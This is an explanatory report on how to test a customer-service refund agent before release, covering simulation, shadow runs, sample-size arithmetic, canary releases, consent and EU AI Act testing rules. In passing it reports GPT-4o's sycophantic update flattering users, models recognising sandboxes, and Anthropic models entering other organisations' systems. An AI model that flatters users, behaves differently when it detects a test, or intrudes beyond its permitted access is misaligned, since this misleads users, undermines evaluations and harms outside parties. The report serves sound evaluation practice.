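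This is good evidence that simulated results can look real, which should reduce evaluation awareness, but weaker evidence that they are correct. In a courier's reply, a delivery date of 22 April is just as plausible as 3 April, and the refund depends on which date is given. The shop should restore a copy of its own order database wherever it can, and use simulated results only for outside services.

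Rare failures are also hard to detect. With about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, Williams and colleagues could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only above a rate of about 1 in 35,000, and only by assuming that their search finds anything that occurs at least ten times. A disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million.

### Shadow runs

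Traffic changes while an operator prepares a release. In OpenAI's data, the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, perhaps partly because of edits to the system prompt. A shadow run avoids this problem because both versions receive the same requests on the same day.

It also makes comparison quick. If the two versions disagree about 60 refunds a day, one person can read them all in three hours, at three minutes each. The conversations where the versions agree provide little evidence about which is better, as in the case-by-case comparison of test results. But the shop must block the new version's refund tool, and once the versions give different answers, the customer's next message responds to the old version. A shadow run can therefore show where version 2.5 would first act differently, but not how customers would react.

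### How much live traffic an experiment needs

Suppose the shop hopes that version 2.5 halves the rate of wrongful refunds, from 0.5% to 0.25%. For a randomized comparison with two groups of equal size, the usual approximation for the number of conversations per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. Here n is 7.85 × 0.00747 / 0.00000625, or about 9,400. Two groups need 18,800 conversations, slightly less than two days of traffic.

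This assumes that the shop can identify every wrongful refund, for instance by checking delivery dates in the warehouse's data. If it instead counted flags from the judge model with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, it would have to distinguish a flag rate of 2.44% from one of 2.22%. That would take about 74,000 conversations per group, or 15 days in all.

The shop should assign versions by customer, not by conversation. Otherwise, a customer refused by one version could return and get the other, which would make the difference between them harder to measure. Several conversations with one customer also provide less information than the same number with different customers, so the number of conversations needed is somewhat higher. The shop should also fix the length of the experiment in advance. If it checked the results ten times and stopped at the first significant difference, its chance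 of a false alarm would rise from 5% to about 19%.

A canary release can quickly reveal only large changes in the error rate. With 1% of the traffic, version 2.5 handles 100 conversations a day. If a bug made it refund 5% of them wrongly, the shop could expect five errors on the first day instead of none or one, and would notice. Detecting a halving of the error rate would take weeks. Comparing the canary group with last week's traffic would be a mistake, because a sale or a courier strike may have changed the requests since then.

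A live experiment of practical size reveals little about very rare failures. If 30,000 live conversations contain no leak of another customer's address, the true rate could still be 1 in 10,000, since at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none (0.9999 to the power of 30,000). At the shop, that would mean one leak a day. Sandbox tests suit this kind of failure better because the shop can create the dangerous situation thousands of times.

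### When the live numbers look good

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to the company, its offline evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in live randomized comparisons seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the favourable results.

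The experiment may well have measured users' preferences correctly, but people can like an answer that is bad for them, so a larger sample would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong measure. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have encouraged the flattery.

GPT-4o was answering questions rather than operating tools, but satisfaction ratings would mislead the shop too. Like complaints, they would favour the more generous version. The shop needs to measure wrongful refunds and wrongful refusals directly, and when a tester raises a specific worry, it needs to delay the release until someone has investigated.

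### Andon Market

A randomized comparison can only measure outcomes the operator chose in advance. Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in Project Vend, took a more open-ended approach with Andon Market, a shop where an AI agent manages real staff and real money.

An experiment like this can reveal problems that testers wouldn't have thought to simulate. For example, an agent that draws up a rota has to deal with an employee who is ill, which happens in a simulation only if a tester includes it. The results are hard to generalise, though. There is no second shop run by a person or another model for comparison, so if the shop loses money, the cause could be the agent, the location or the season. The operator also can't rerun the same month with a different prompt.

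The possible harm also differs from that of a wrongful refund, because an employee who loses shifts through an agent's mistake loses wages, and a correction may come too late to pay the rent. An operator can limit this harm by guaranteeing pay and having a person approve any decision about someone's job. These protections make the test less realistic, but the operator still learns what the agent would have decided.

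### Consent and the law

Andon Market's staff can agree to work for an agent when they take the job, if they are told about it. Walk-in customers may not know they are part of an experiment. The three organisations in Anthropic's incidents and the people targeted from UK AISI's tests had no choice. Replayed conversations raise a milder version of the problem, because the user has agreed to let OpenAI use her data but the colleague she complains about in the conversation has not.

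Asking for permission also affects the result, because customers who volunteer to try a new refund agent are probably more patient than the rest, and a fraudster may volunteer in the hope that the new version is easier to deceive. For small and reversible changes, many companies run experiments without asking each customer. The shop can defend this more easily if it protects customers who might lose money. Only wrongful refusals cost customers money, so a person could review every refusal by version 2.5 during the experiment and pay those who were entitled to a refund.

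The EU's AI Act has two sets of rules for testing a system before it goes on the market. One set, in Article 57, covers regulatory sandboxes. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement rather than a sealed computer environment. A company develops and tests its system for a limited time under a plan agreed with a public authority, which may include tests on real people. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it faces no administrative fines for breaches of the Act, but it remains liable for damage to others. The original Act required every member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026, but amendments in 2026 extended the deadline.

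Article 60 covers real-world tests of high-risk systems outside a regulatory sandbox. The provider must submit a plan to the market surveillance authority and obtain its approval. A test can last six months and be extended once, for up to another six. Participants must give informed consent, with a narrow exception for law enforcement, and may leave at any time without giving a reason. The provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

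The refund agent probably isn't a high-risk system, so these conditions wouldn't apply to the shop, though data protection and consumer law still would. The conditions also do little for people a test reaches by accident. A tester can't ask for consent from a stranger whose website happens to share a name with a fictional company, so only containment protects that person.

### The arguments over live experiments

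One reason to run live experiments is that the alternatives have measurable errors. Simulated customers are more cooperative than real ones, models can often recognise a sandbox, and even a simulation built on real conversations underestimated one kind of misbehaviour 21-fold. Every new version eventually reaches real customers, and a careful experiment exposes fewer of them to an untested agent than an ordinary release does. If the shop skipped the experiment and gave version 2.5 to everyone at once, a fault would affect 10,000 conversations a day instead of 100, and the shop would have no comparison group to help it notice the fault.

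Opponents can reply that this argument assumes the operator will release the agent anyway. If the operator is willing to abandon the agent, the people in the experiment bear an avoidable risk. The experiment may also provide weaker evidence than it appears to, since ordinary traffic contains few of the rare or malicious requests that do the most damage, and the operator can measure the wrong outcome, as happened with GPT-4o. Some effects are also irreversible. For example, Anthropic could notify the organisations whose systems its models had entered, but it couldn't undo the intrusion.

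Much of the disagreement disappears once the operator specifies the worst thing the agent could do during the experiment. An agent that can only issue refunds, capped at £40 each, can cost the shop at most £4,000 a day over 100 conversations, and a person can correct every wrongful refusal. A live experiment is easy to justify in that case, once the operator has fixed the faults found in the sandbox and the shadow run. An agent with a browser, an email account and open internet access has no such limit on the harm it could do. Its operator must first impose limits through an allowlist, spending caps and human approval for anything irreversible, and then test whether they hold before any outsider depends on them.
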